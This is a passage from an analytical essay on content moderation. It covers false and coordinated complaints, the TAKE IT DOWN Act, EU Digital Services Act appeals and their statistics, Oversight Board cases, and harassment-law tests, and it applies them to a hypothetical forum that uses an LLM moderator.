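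False copyright complaints can get a Meta account suspended because Meta doesn't check complainants' identities before it acts, and counts complaints towards a suspension before anyone has established that they are true. In an Indian court case, Meta acknowledged that 13 copyright strikes against one user were fraudulent, and restored the account. *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026), by the Indian digital-rights organisation SFLC.in, reports that several creators have come to the organisation with similar problems.

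Other campaigns are political. In April 2022, Meta announced that it had removed a network of about 200 accounts run from Russia. The operators had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false reports against their targets, mostly people in Ukraine and Russia, accusing them of hate speech, bullying and other violations. People outside the platforms cannot easily tell how common such campaigns are, because most known cases are ones that a company caught and chose to publicise.

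A large number of reports looks persuasive because independent reports are strong evidence when combined. If each multiplies the odds by 3, as an honest account did in the example above, three of them multiply the odds by 27 and raise a probability of 20% to 87%. If one person sends all three from different accounts, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 43%. A moderator that simply counts reports will therefore be most confident when someone has organised a large number of them.

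The forum can reduce this risk by treating reports that arrive together, use similar wording or come from new accounts as a single report. It shouldn't ignore them, because a real victim's friends may also report a post within the same hour. The prompt for an LLM moderator should probably leave out the number of reports and include only the distinct facts they contain. Ten reports calling the Grandma post's author cruel give the model no more information than one. If one of the ten links to a message where he joked about her diagnosis, that link matters however many people sent it.

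When deciding whether to suspend a member, the forum should count the member's posts that a moderator has found to violate the policy, not the complaints against the member. Otherwise, a member who never broke a rule can be suspended over ten false complaints.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect*. The duty covers most websites and apps that host users' content. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

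The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this part of the law. Its first public steps, which Newsroom America reported the day after the duty took effect, were to open a complaints website and send warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised people to report any platform that had not removed an image after 48 hours. No FTC case against a platform seems to have become public by then.

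The TAKE IT DOWN Act has modest safeguards against false requests. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what a request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that there was no consent, and contact details. An authorised representative may also make the request. Unlike the DMCA, the Act has no counter-notice procedure. It also has no specific penalty for a false request, and it protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith.

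The platform therefore has a strong incentive to remove an image when in doubt. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that a request is justified, keeping the image up means an expected penalty of about $2,650 (0.05 × $53,088), while removing it means none. Someone who wants to hurt a performer who sells intimate pictures of herself could exploit this by pretending to be her and requesting their removal.

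Even so, deference is much easier to defend here than it is for the Grandma post. One reason is the difference in harm. A moderator should remove a post when

probability of a violation × harm of leaving it up > probability of no violation × harm of wrongly removing it.

Suppose leaving up a non-consensual intimate image does 50 times as much harm as removing one that its subject was happy to share. Removal is then right whenever the probability of a violation is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. For the map joke, suppose leaving up real mockery is only twice as bad as removing an innocent joke. The moderator should then remove the post only if the probability of mockery is above one-third, the threshold from the beginning of this section. False accounts that lowered the probability from 43% to 27% would change the decision about the joke, but not about the image.

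The other reason is that people have far less to disagree about. Anyone can see whether an image is sexually explicit and shows an identifiable person. (The law's definition is narrow, and the Instagram video of a woman whose underwear was briefly visible would probably fall outside it.) Once the subject's refusal is clear, hardly anyone disputes that publishing the image harms her. The platform has to take her word only on whether she consented, which she is in an excellent position to know. With the Grandma post, even an honest target can be wrong about what the author meant.

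An LLM moderator could check within seconds whether a request is complete and the image fits the definition, leaving most of the 48 hours for people to investigate suspicious requests. These include a request from a new account claiming to be a well-known performer, or dozens of requests filed at once against the same publisher. The model can't judge consent from the picture, even if the person is smiling.

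### Penalties for abusive complaints

Copyright law penalises false complaints, but the penalty rarely deters anybody. Under the DMCA, a person who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright is liable for damages, but the victim has to sue and prove that the complainant knew the claim was false. A complainant must also state, under penalty of perjury, that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner, though this penalty doesn't cover the claim that the material infringes. Urban and colleagues recommended extending the perjury penalty to the whole complaint and making damages easier to win.

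Platforms can act faster than courts. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools, although an impersonator can presumably open another.

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to suspend abusive complainants. After a warning, a platform must stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. A notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see, without any real analysis, that it has no basis. Before suspending someone, the platform must consider the number of such notices, their share of everything the person has submitted, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. It must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Small companies are exempt. The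 duty to suspend complainants covers notices of illegal content and appeals within the platform, so an ordinary report that a joke breaks a forum's own rules would generally fall outside it.

This standard stops only crude abuse. Automattic reports that lawyers and private individuals cite the DSA in demands to remove allegedly defamatory posts, where fact and opinion are often hard to separate. Such a demand may be mistaken or intended to silence a critic, but it is rarely obviously absurd. A language model can also help a complainant make a weak notice look credible enough to avoid a suspension.

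But a stricter standard could easily punish the wrong person. The target of the Grandma post has seen twelve posts. Suppose she truthfully reported the first eleven, and the moderator, working only from the words, rejected every report. A rule that suspends complainants after eleven rejected reports would stop her from reporting the twelfth. The DSA's standard would protect her, because a layperson couldn't dismiss her reports without looking into them. The forum should adopt that standard and count a report against its sender only when she has stated something that the records contradict or has pretended to be someone else, not when the moderator has merely rejected her interpretation.

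### Victims who stay silent

Some people will object that if moderators treat complainants as possible liars, real victims will expect disbelief and stop reporting. They may add that false complaints are a smaller problem than this underreporting.

There is good evidence that most people who see potentially harmful content online don't report it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that two-thirds of 13- to 24-year-olds had recently seen such content, but only 17% reported it. About a fifth said they didn't report it because they didn't think it would make a difference. Many of these young people were bystanders rather than targets, and some of what they saw may have been trivial. Enock and colleagues' participants, who were also bystanders, flagged only about half of the abusive comments they read.

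Deliberate lies also seem to be fairly rare when the accusation is serious. Lisak and colleagues classified 5.9% of 136 sexual assaults reported at an American university over ten years as false (*False Allegations of Sexual Assault*, 2010). That figure counts only the reports that investigators showed to be false, and many other cases never reached a conclusion, so some lies may have gone undetected. More importantly, reporting an assault is slow, public and often humiliating, which discourages lying, while reporting a post takes a few seconds and nobody else learns of it. The low rate of false assault reports is therefore weak evidence that false reports of posts are rare.

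The objection is right about one common response to abuse, which is to make complaining harder. Suppose the forum in the first example requires an identity document from everyone who writes an account, and this deters half of the people behind the 480 accounts of permitted posts and 40% of the 180 people with a real violation to report. That leaves 108 true accounts and 240 others, so the probability of a violation rises only from 27% to 31%. The forum has lost 72 genuine complaints and still can't remove a post based on an account alone. In the same example, checking each account against the records gave a probability of 75% and required nothing more from the complainant.

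However, the records confirm nothing in 36 of the 180 true accounts, perhaps because the earlier insults were private messages that the author has since deleted. These 36 are among 468 unconfirmed accounts, so a moderator that relied only on these figures would give each an 8% chance of being true and dismiss it. The forum should tell complainants whose accounts are unconfirmed that it couldn't confirm them, without accusing anyone of lying, and let them add more information. It can also offer help that doesn't depend on their being believed, such as a way to block the author. Being blocked does the author very little harm, even if the complainant is lying.

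## What appeals can and cannot show

Appeals let a complainant ask for another review when the forum couldn't confirm their account, and let an author ask for one when they think the moderator believed a false account. Appeals also produce statistics, which people often treat as a measure of how frequently a moderator is wrong.

### Authors and complainants

Authors can appeal when the moderator removes their posts, and complainants can appeal when it rejects their reports. Tumblr, a blogging site owned by Automattic, has long let users challenge action against their own blogs. It introduced appeals for complainants only when European law required them, according to Automattic's *EU Number of Appeals*. The appeal form lists grounds for appeal and has a box for the user's own words.

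Hardly any complainants appeal. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* counts 8,288 appeals from users whose own posts or accounts were affected, and Tumblr approved 42% of them. Complainants sent 153, but 144 of these didn't challenge an earlier decision. Some, for example, reported something new. Tumblr approved one of the remaining nine.

The Oversight Board hears both kinds of appeal about Meta's platforms, and a complainant brought the bathroom video to it. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, also hears both. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, although YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the law.

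### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 20 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, about a decision to restrict their content or account. People who reported content can also complain about the platform's decision on their report. If a complaint gives sufficient reason to think the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone.

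An LLM moderator may therefore sort appeals or draft an answer, but it may not make the final decision. It is less clear how much a person has to do. Someone who approves a model's recommendation every ten seconds is barely supervising it. Small companies are exempt, so the forum could probably let its model decide appeals alone, though that would be unwise.

Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine such bodies in eight countries. Two of the authors work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin. Platforms bear the costs, and users pay nothing, except at one body that charges a nominal fee. A body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform doesn't have to follow the decision, but it must engage with the process in good faith.

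These appeals are mostly about the platforms' own policies. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, and the rest because somebody had reported content as illegal.

A right to appeal does little for the target of the Grandma post if she can't use it to explain the joke. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals make it hard for users to say why they disagree or to supply evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denies breaking the law. The Commission's action against Meta was still under way in February 2026, according to MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026).

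### How often appeals succeed

Users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves since the Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to figures the European Commission published in February 2026.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of them. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 39.9% at Instagram, 30.1% at Facebook, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and didn't disclose any outcomes. Many platforms filed new reports in August 2026, so the rates have probably changed.

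Platforms must also report error rates for their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. But Maynard's totals combine reversals of automated and human decisions, so they can't show whether LLM moderators' decisions are reversed more or less often than human moderators' decisions.

Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. The outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform.

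Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The table includes only disputes in which the staff saw the post.

| Policy area | Removals reviewed | Overturned | Posts left up, reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and bullying | 40 | 43% | 79 | 37% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% | 1,433 | 70% |
| Violence and crime | 20 | 60% | 183 | 75% |
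| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% | 18 | 61% |
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65% | 19 | 0% |
| All areas | nearly 600 | 52% | more than 2,100 | 63% |

The figures suggest that platforms remove too many posts about restricted goods and leave up too much hate speech. The harassment figures, which matter most for the target of the Grandma post, rest on only 79 complaints about posts left up, so chance alone could move the 37% by about ten points in either direction.

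The hate-speech figure also depends heavily on who complained. More than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and the Centre sided with them in 68% of those disputes. Such groups have trained staff who can choose clear cases. Without the hate-speech cases, the overturn rate for posts left up falls from 63% to 47%. An organisation can easily collect racist comments, but it can't know that a joke about a map refers to somebody's illness, so the data will rarely include insults like this one unless their targets appeal.

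### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions that year. After reviewing the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases, 72% of the total, the platform never sent the content, so the Centre found for the user by default.

Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in about a third of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Defaults are rarer when a user complains about a post that is still up, because the Centre can follow the link to it.

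A default shows only that the platform didn't cooperate, not whether its decision was right. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed, but decided against the platform in 88% of cases when defaults are included. That is close to the 85.5% in Maynard's totals, which probably include many defaults too. Maynard suggests that the cases reaching this stage may be stronger or that platforms may judge themselves too generously, but missing content may explain much of the 85.5%.

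User Rights had a similar problem. Eder and colleagues report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but the rate was 72.1% where it examined the substance. In cases about restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on the fact that information was missing.

Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Users who went to User Rights got what they wanted 69% of the time in disputes with TikTok, but less than 7% of the time in disputes with Meta. Some succeeded before User Rights made a decision, because it first sends the complainant's explanation to the platform. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform then corrected its decision voluntarily. The explanation may have persuaded the platform, or the platform may have reviewed the case properly for the first time.

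### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate". It would measure the error rate if the people who appealed were a random sample of everyone affected, but people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. Of the authors of those 100 posts, 60% appeal, which makes 60 appeals. Of the other 900 authors, 10% appeal, which makes 90. If the reviewers are always right, they overturn 60 of the 150 decisions, or 40%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. In terms of odds:

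Odds that an appealed removal is wrong = odds that any removal is wrong × (share of wrong removals appealed ÷ share of correct removals appealed)

Suppose that one removal in ten is wrong, and that users are six times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a correct one. The odds that a removal is wrong are 1 to 9 overall but 6 to 9 among appealed removals, which is a probability of 40%. People outside the platform can't work out the error rate from the overturn rate alone, because they don't know how much more likely users are to appeal a wrong removal.

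| Wrong removals, of 1,000 | Share of wrong removals appealed | Share of correct removals appealed | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 10% | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60 of 600 | 10% |
| 400 | 60% | 60% | 240 of 600 | 40% |

The first two platforms make the same number of mistakes, but the first has four times the overturn rate. The third has the same overturn rate as the first but makes four times as many mistakes. YouTube's overturn rate of 9.6% and TikTok's of 46.2% therefore don't show that YouTube moderates better. In the same half-year, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, so hopeless appeals may partly explain its low rate.

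The calculation also assumes perfect reviewers. If they noticed only half of the mistakes, they would overturn 30 of the 150 decisions, and the platform would seem to have improved. In the extreme case, an LLM moderator reviews appeals against its own decisions, with the same prompt and the same post. It will nearly always reach the same decision again, so the overturn rate will be close to zero however bad its decisions are.

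Appeals give a minimum for the number of mistakes. If the reviewers were right to overturn 60 of 1,000 removals, the platform made at least 60 mistakes. To estimate the total, the platform has to check a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody appealed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced a figure for the company's enforcement precision worldwide. Precision is the share of removals that are correct, which is what people usually want to learn from an overturn rate.

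### When complainants don't appeal

Complainants have more reasons than authors not to appeal. An author notices that his post is gone, but a complainant may not learn that the moderator rejected her report. Appealing also means dwelling on the insult again, and she may doubt that a second reviewer will understand the joke if the first didn't.

Suppose the same platform rejects 1,000 reports, 200 of them wrongly. If 2% of the people whose reports it wrongly rejected appeal, and 1% of the others do, it receives 12 appeals and overturns four rejections. The overturn rate is 33%, lower than the 40% for removals, although the platform is wrong about reports twice as often.

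The raw counts are even more misleading. Appeals have uncovered 60 wrongly removed posts and four wrongly rejected reports, a ratio of 15 to 1, when the true ratio is 1 to 2. If the platform adjusts its LLM moderator's prompt until the model gets the overturned decisions right, nearly all of the examples will push it towards leaving posts up. The model was already leaving too much up, and the appeals data will make the change look like a success. Tumblr's figures are even more lopsided, with 3,488 successful appeals from affected users and one from a complainant.

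The forum can correct for this by checking rejected reports that nobody appealed. In the example, a random sample of 100 would contain about 20 mistakes, five times as many as all the appeals found. But a reviewer who sees only the post will repeat the moderator's mistake about the Grandma joke. The forum should therefore ask the complainants in the sample whether they want to add anything, and tell them that their answers could change the decision.

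### A journalist who knew people at Meta

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Oversight Board's first decision on banning an account. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face and called her a whore in a third post. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist then complained to employees she knew. After one internal review, Meta removed the post with the insult. Only a second review identified the threats, and Meta then banned the account permanently.

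The Board agreed with the ban but was seriously concerned about how Meta had reached it. A target without the journalist's contacts would have had no recourse. The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline, which was evidence that the threats were credible. Meta might not have known this when the posts appeared, but it could have asked her when she complained. The threats broke the policy regardless of her account, which mattered mainly for judging how dangerous they were and how severe the penalty should be.

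The Board was also worried about how Meta treated the account holder. Earlier action might have given him more chances to change his behaviour. Meta's public pages contradicted each other: one listed a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, and another listed it after ten. On Instagram, the only intermediate penalty was a ban on live broadcasts, which many users never make. Meta had imposed such restrictions on him ten times before it removed his account.

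More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them without an explanation they could understand, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. These people chose to write in, so their comments can't show how common wrongful bans are. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban was often through more AI. This seems to conflict with the June report that people usually handle Meta's appeals, unless Meta handles appeals of bans differently from appeals of posts.

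The Oversight Board proposed letting users give written reasons for an appeal, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire". It argued that an appeal is ineffective if the platform runs the same inputs through the same automated process again. It accepted that AI could make reviews more accurate, provided the system considers what the user has written and people get priority in borderline cases. These were principles for the industry rather than formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot.

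Bans can raise doubts even when nobody appeals. In December 2026, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a review of a ban based on an account's name and profile picture. The picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and the name contained a racial slur. Two users had reported the account for hateful conduct, but a human reviewer decided that the picture broke a different policy, on dangerous organisations. The account holder didn't appeal, so an overturn rate could not include the ban. Meta referred the case to the Board because it found such judgements difficult.

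### When the policy is at fault

Suppose the forum has adopted the list of banned words, and the target of the Grandma post appeals after the moderator leaves the post up. She explains the joke and links to the eleven earlier posts. The reviewer believes her but upholds the decision, because the post names no condition and contains no listed word. The upheld decision then counts in the forum's statistics as evidence that the moderator works well.

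An appeal can reveal a faulty policy only if someone reviews the policy itself. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights, and makes no general observations on policy in its decisions. This keeps the task manageable, but a platform that consistently applies a harsh or careless rule can have every decision upheld.

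The Oversight Board (2024) also examines whether a decision was in line with Meta's values and human-rights commitments. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and the Board can recommend changes to the rules. After the case of the women's health campaigner, whose altered video fell outside Meta's rule on manipulated imagery, the Board called for stronger bullying rules against AI images of people who aren't in the public eye.

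Meta's former rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", shows why counting successful appeals isn't enough. Meta used to remove any post that applied the word to somebody on its list of dangerous people. A reviewer who checked a removal only against that rule would have upheld it even if the post was a neutral news report. Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice and ended the blanket ban after the Board's recommendation. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts 74% of its more than 300 recommendations since 2021 as implemented or in progress.

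Progress on the Oversight Board's recommendations can be slow, though. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 listed 43 recommendations about its policies, of which six were complete, 34 in progress and three long term.

### From one appeal to a new clause

For every appeal, a reviewer should record whether the moderator applied the policy correctly and whether the policy produced a sensible result, so that the forum can revise its policy much faster. In the case of the Grandma post, the moderator applied the list correctly, but the result was not sensible. The forum should tell the target both findings, since "we followed our rules, and we think they missed something" is more honest than "we found no violation".

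Appeals with those two answers should go to whoever writes the policy, sorted by clause. A single appeal may reveal a gap, because the target has explained how somebody can mock an illness without naming it, but it can't show how often this happens. The staff should look for similar posts among reports that nobody appealed, and ask other members with health conditions what they think. Otherwise, a new clause may suit only one articulate complainant, or a group that has organised a dozen appeals.

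The staff might then draft the narrower rule about repeated jokes that allude to a symptom. An LLM moderator makes such a draft easy to test. The staff can have it apply the old and new clauses to a year's 2,400 reported posts (200 a month), with whatever context the forum has kept, and read only the posts whose labels change. Suppose 30 posts change from permitted to violating, and the staff think 22 are mockery and eight are friendly jokes. They can look at what the eight have in common, redraft the clause and run the test again. The test will miss insults that nobody reported or explained, so 22 is a minimum.

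Once the forum adopts the clause, the target's account has changed the written rule for everyone. The next person mocked this way still has to supply the facts about her illness, but she no longer has to persuade a moderator that a joke about a symptom can break the rules. The forum can explain the rule with an invented example in the model's prompt, so it doesn't have to expose the first complainant's medical history.

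The forum could remove the old post, because the new clause would prohibit it if somebody posted it today. But the forum shouldn't warn or suspend the author for breaking a rule that didn't exist when he wrote it. If he makes a thirteenth joke after the forum has announced the change, he will have had fair notice.

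## Combining the complainant's perception with an outside test

The forum's new clause covers repeated jokes about a symptom, but members will find other ways to degrade each other, and the forum can't write a clause for each in advance. Harassment law has dealt with this problem for decades with a two-part test of whether the complainant found the conduct degrading and whether it was reasonable to find it so.

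### Harris and the two conditions

In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Teresa Harris, a manager at an equipment rental company. The company's president, Charles Hardy, told her in front of colleagues, "You're a woman, what do you know", suggested that they go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise, and asked her and other women to take coins from his front trouser pocket. When she complained, he said he was only joking, apologised and promised to stop. He started again within weeks, and she left.

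The trial court called it a close case but ruled against her, because it did not think Hardy's conduct severe enough to seriously affect her psychological well-being. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement and sent the case back. It chose a middle path between punishing every offensive remark and waiting until the victim has a breakdown:

Abusive environment = the victim perceives it as abusive, and a reasonable person would too.

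The law covered Hardy's conduct only if both Harris and a reasonable person would have minded it. If Harris hadn't minded, the conduct would not have changed her working conditions. To decide what a reasonable person would think, a court looks at all the circumstances. No single factor is essential, but the court may consider how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating or merely an offensive remark, and whether it unreasonably interfered with the victim's work.

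The target of the Grandma post meets the first condition, since she says the posts humiliate her and nobody has a specific reason to doubt her. The number of posts helps her meet the second, though each joke is mild. Interference with work has no exact equivalent on a forum, but the moderator could check whether she has stopped posting in threads where the author is active.

*Harris* concerns an environment, but an LLM moderator usually labels one post at a time. If it judges twelve mild jokes separately, it may well permit all twelve. To use this test, the forum would have to show the model the whole series and have it judge the posts together. The forum would also need a different remedy. If the series degrades the complainant but no single post does, telling the author to leave her alone makes more sense than deleting the twelfth joke.

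Justice Antonin Scalia joined the decision, knowing of no better alternative, but objected that the Court had listed several factors without indicating how much of each was necessary, which left "virtually unguided juries" to decide. The same objection applies to a prompt that lists factors without weights, although the forum can reduce the problem by including a few examples of decided cases.

### Section 26, element by element

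British law breaks the question into more parts. Under section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010*, as the official notes explain it, the main type of harassment is unwanted conduct that relates to a protected characteristic and has the purpose or effect of violating the complainant's dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for her. Section 26(4) lists three things that a tribunal must take into account when it decides whether the conduct had that effect. The Act binds employers and service providers, among others, rather than forum members who insult each other, but the forum could copy the structure of its test.

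| Element | Applied to the Grandma post |
|---|---|
| Unwanted conduct | She has reported it, so she doesn't want it |
| Related to a protected characteristic | "Grandma" relates to age; the map relates to disability only if it refers to her memory |
| Purpose | Met if the author meant to humiliate her |
| Effect: her perception, 26(4)(a) | She says that the posts humiliate her |
| Effect: other circumstances, 26(4)(b) | The eleven earlier posts, what the author knew, whether she used to joke along |
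| Effect: whether it is reasonable, 26(4)(c) | Whether a sensible person in her place could feel degraded by the series |

This structure changes the case in two ways. Under the forum's health clause, everything depended on what the map meant, but the nickname relates to age regardless. And because purpose and effect are alternatives, the author's intentions can count against him but don't have to be proved. If he replied to her message about her diagnosis and started the jokes the next day, the moderator can find that his purpose was to humiliate her, without applying section 26(4). If his intentions remain unclear, the moderator can still consider the effect.

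*The Future of Equality*, a report from the British think tank Policy Exchange, complains that the claimant's perception sometimes leaves too little room for an objective assessment. The test's wording partly allows this, since it only requires a tribunal to take perception and reasonableness "into account". In *Pemberton v. Inwood* (2018), however, the Court of Appeal treated both as necessary, so conduct does not have the prohibited effect if the claimant didn't perceive it that way or if that perception was unreasonable. On that reading, the complaint is about how some tribunals apply the test, not the test itself.

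### Whose reasonableness?

A reasonable-person test has to adopt someone's perspective, and for a long time it was a man's. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), Kerry Ellison, a tax agent, had received strange love letters from a colleague she hardly knew. The trial judge thought the matter trivial, but a federal appeals court asked how a reasonable woman would have seen it. The majority argued that women have more reason to fear that unwanted attention will end in assault, and that a standard that ignores sex tends to reflect men's experience. One of the three judges dissented, preferring a sex-neutral standard.

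Two years later, the Supreme Court referred to a reasonable *person* in *Harris* and cited *Ellison* only on whether a victim must show psychological injury. The choice between "reasonable person" and "reasonable woman" may matter less than either side supposed, because the trial court in *Harris* had asked how a "reasonable woman manager" would have reacted and still ruled against the plaintiff.

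The philosopher Susan Dimock argues that the reasonable woman standard also over-generalises. Ratings of offensive posts support this, because members of the same group disagree with each other nearly as often as they disagree with outsiders. If the forum asks its model to imagine "a reasonable person with a memory illness", the model may produce a stereotype of a frail and easily confused woman.

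Ellison's case depended largely on facts about her situation, such as how little she knew the man and what women in general have to fear from such men. The forum can therefore keep the ordinary reasonable-person standard and tell the model that this person knows about the complainant's memory illness, knows that the author was told about it in March, and knows that this is the twelfth joke. The Supreme Court later took a similar approach in *Oncale v. Sundowner* (1998), where it asked how the conduct would seem to a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position.

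The result of the test depends on how much of the complainant's life counts as part of their "position". For example, a gay member's friends may use as a greeting a slur that men once shouted while beating him up. Most reasonable people would not find the greeting degrading, but a reasonable person with exactly his memories probably would. Each experience the moderator adds makes the imagined person more like the complainant, until the two agree by definition and the test no longer provides an outside check.

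A workable limit is to include only what the author knew or had good reason to know. The man's history then counts from the day he tells the others about it, and the target's illness counts if she had mentioned it in a thread that the author read. This limit makes sense for decisions about whether to remove the author's post or warn him, but not for decisions that affect only what the complainant sees.

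### A test of perception alone

British police used a definition with no outside test for more than 25 years. In 1993, a gang of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in London, and the police badly mishandled the investigation. Sir William Macpherson's public inquiry (1999) blamed this partly on institutional racism. It recommended that the police define a racist incident as any incident "perceived to be racist by the victim or any other person". The inquiry also wanted the police to record and investigate non-crimes with the same commitment as crimes, in a passage quoted in the NPCC and College of Policing's *Review of non-crime hate incidents Terms of reference* (2025). (The NPCC is the National Police Chiefs' Council, and the College is the profession's standards body.)

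Macpherson had good reason to leave out an outside test, because the police would have applied it. Officers had failed to recognise a racist murder, and a definition that relied on their judgement could have failed in the same way. A forum has the same reason to be cautious about an outside test if the moderator applying it often misses a certain kind of abuse.

The police later extended the idea to religion, disability, sexual orientation and other characteristics. Lawful conduct that somebody perceived as hostile became a "non-crime hate incident". The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against the practice, quotes 2014 guidance under which victims didn't have to justify their belief, officers were not to challenge it directly, and nobody needed evidence of hostility.

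Harry Miller, a former police officer, challenged this in court. After one reader complained about his series of tweets on transgender issues, Humberside Police recorded an incident and sent an officer to his workplace. In *Miller v. College of Policing* (2021), the Court of Appeal held that the College's guidance unlawfully interfered with freedom of expression. The court reasoned that people are likely to hold back lawful opinions if the police may keep a record of them, and that the guidance had too few safeguards against irrational complaints. The judges still allowed recording by perception, but they required more protection for the people on record.

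The government responded with a statutory code. According to the College of Policing's *New Code and guidance for non-crime hate incidents* (2023), before officers could include anyone's personal data in a record, there also had to be a real risk of significant harm to people with a particular characteristic, or of a future crime against them.

The code lasted less than three years before ministers decided to scrap it. Reynolds reported in October 2025, in *Review says non-crime hate incidents should not be recorded by police*, that an interim review had called for an end to recording these incidents and that London's Metropolitan Police had stopped investigating them. In January 2026, the College's chair, Herbert, told the House of Lords that the regime was not fit for purpose (*Non-Crime Hate Incidents should be abolished*). On 31 March, ministers accepted all the recommendations of the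 final review, according to the *Government response to non-crime hate incidents final report* (2026).

The College of Policing's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026) describes the replacement, in which trained staff will assess every report. The police will take a report further only if doing so serves a genuine policing purpose. Officers will no longer enter such incidents in the crime database or call anyone involved a "victim" or a "suspect".

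By mid-2026 the old system was being phased out but had not fully ended. The government had amended the Crime and Policing Bill to revoke the 2023 code, and the bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April. The Home Office promised to finish the reforms by the end of the year, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. On 14 July, the College of Policing's *Responding to hate* still linked to a section on recording non-crime incidents based on the reporter's perception.

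### Recording a complaint and acting against a speaker

Perception is still useful as a test after these reforms. The College of Policing still tells officers to record a crime as a hate crime if the victim or anyone else perceives hostility in it, and to ask why the person thinks so. That perception is enough to flag the case, but a court can increase the sentence for hostility only if the prosecution proves it.

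Somebody's perception was enough to create a record of a non-crime incident, and no court later tested that perception because there was nothing to prosecute. The record could still do harm. A proposed amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) would have kept these records out of employers' background checks and required the police to delete them when they found them. LBC, a British radio station, reported that forces would not automatically delete old incidents.

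On the forum, the target's perception should be enough to create a record. If the forum discards every report that the moderator rejects, her twelfth complaint will look like her first, and nobody will see the pattern that *Harris* makes relevant. But the entry should describe the complaint without judging the post's author. "Member D reported this post as mockery of her illness; the moderator permitted it" is true. If the entry instead read "Member Q: eleven incidents of health mockery", it would state a finding that nobody has made, and an LLM moderator that later read it in a prompt would probably treat it as established.

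Like other complaints, these entries shouldn't count towards a suspension, and the forum should delete them after a fixed period, perhaps a year. The forum should apply the outside test before it removes a post or warns an author. This gives complainants most of what Macpherson wanted, which was for somebody to write down what they said and take it seriously, and it does authors very little harm.

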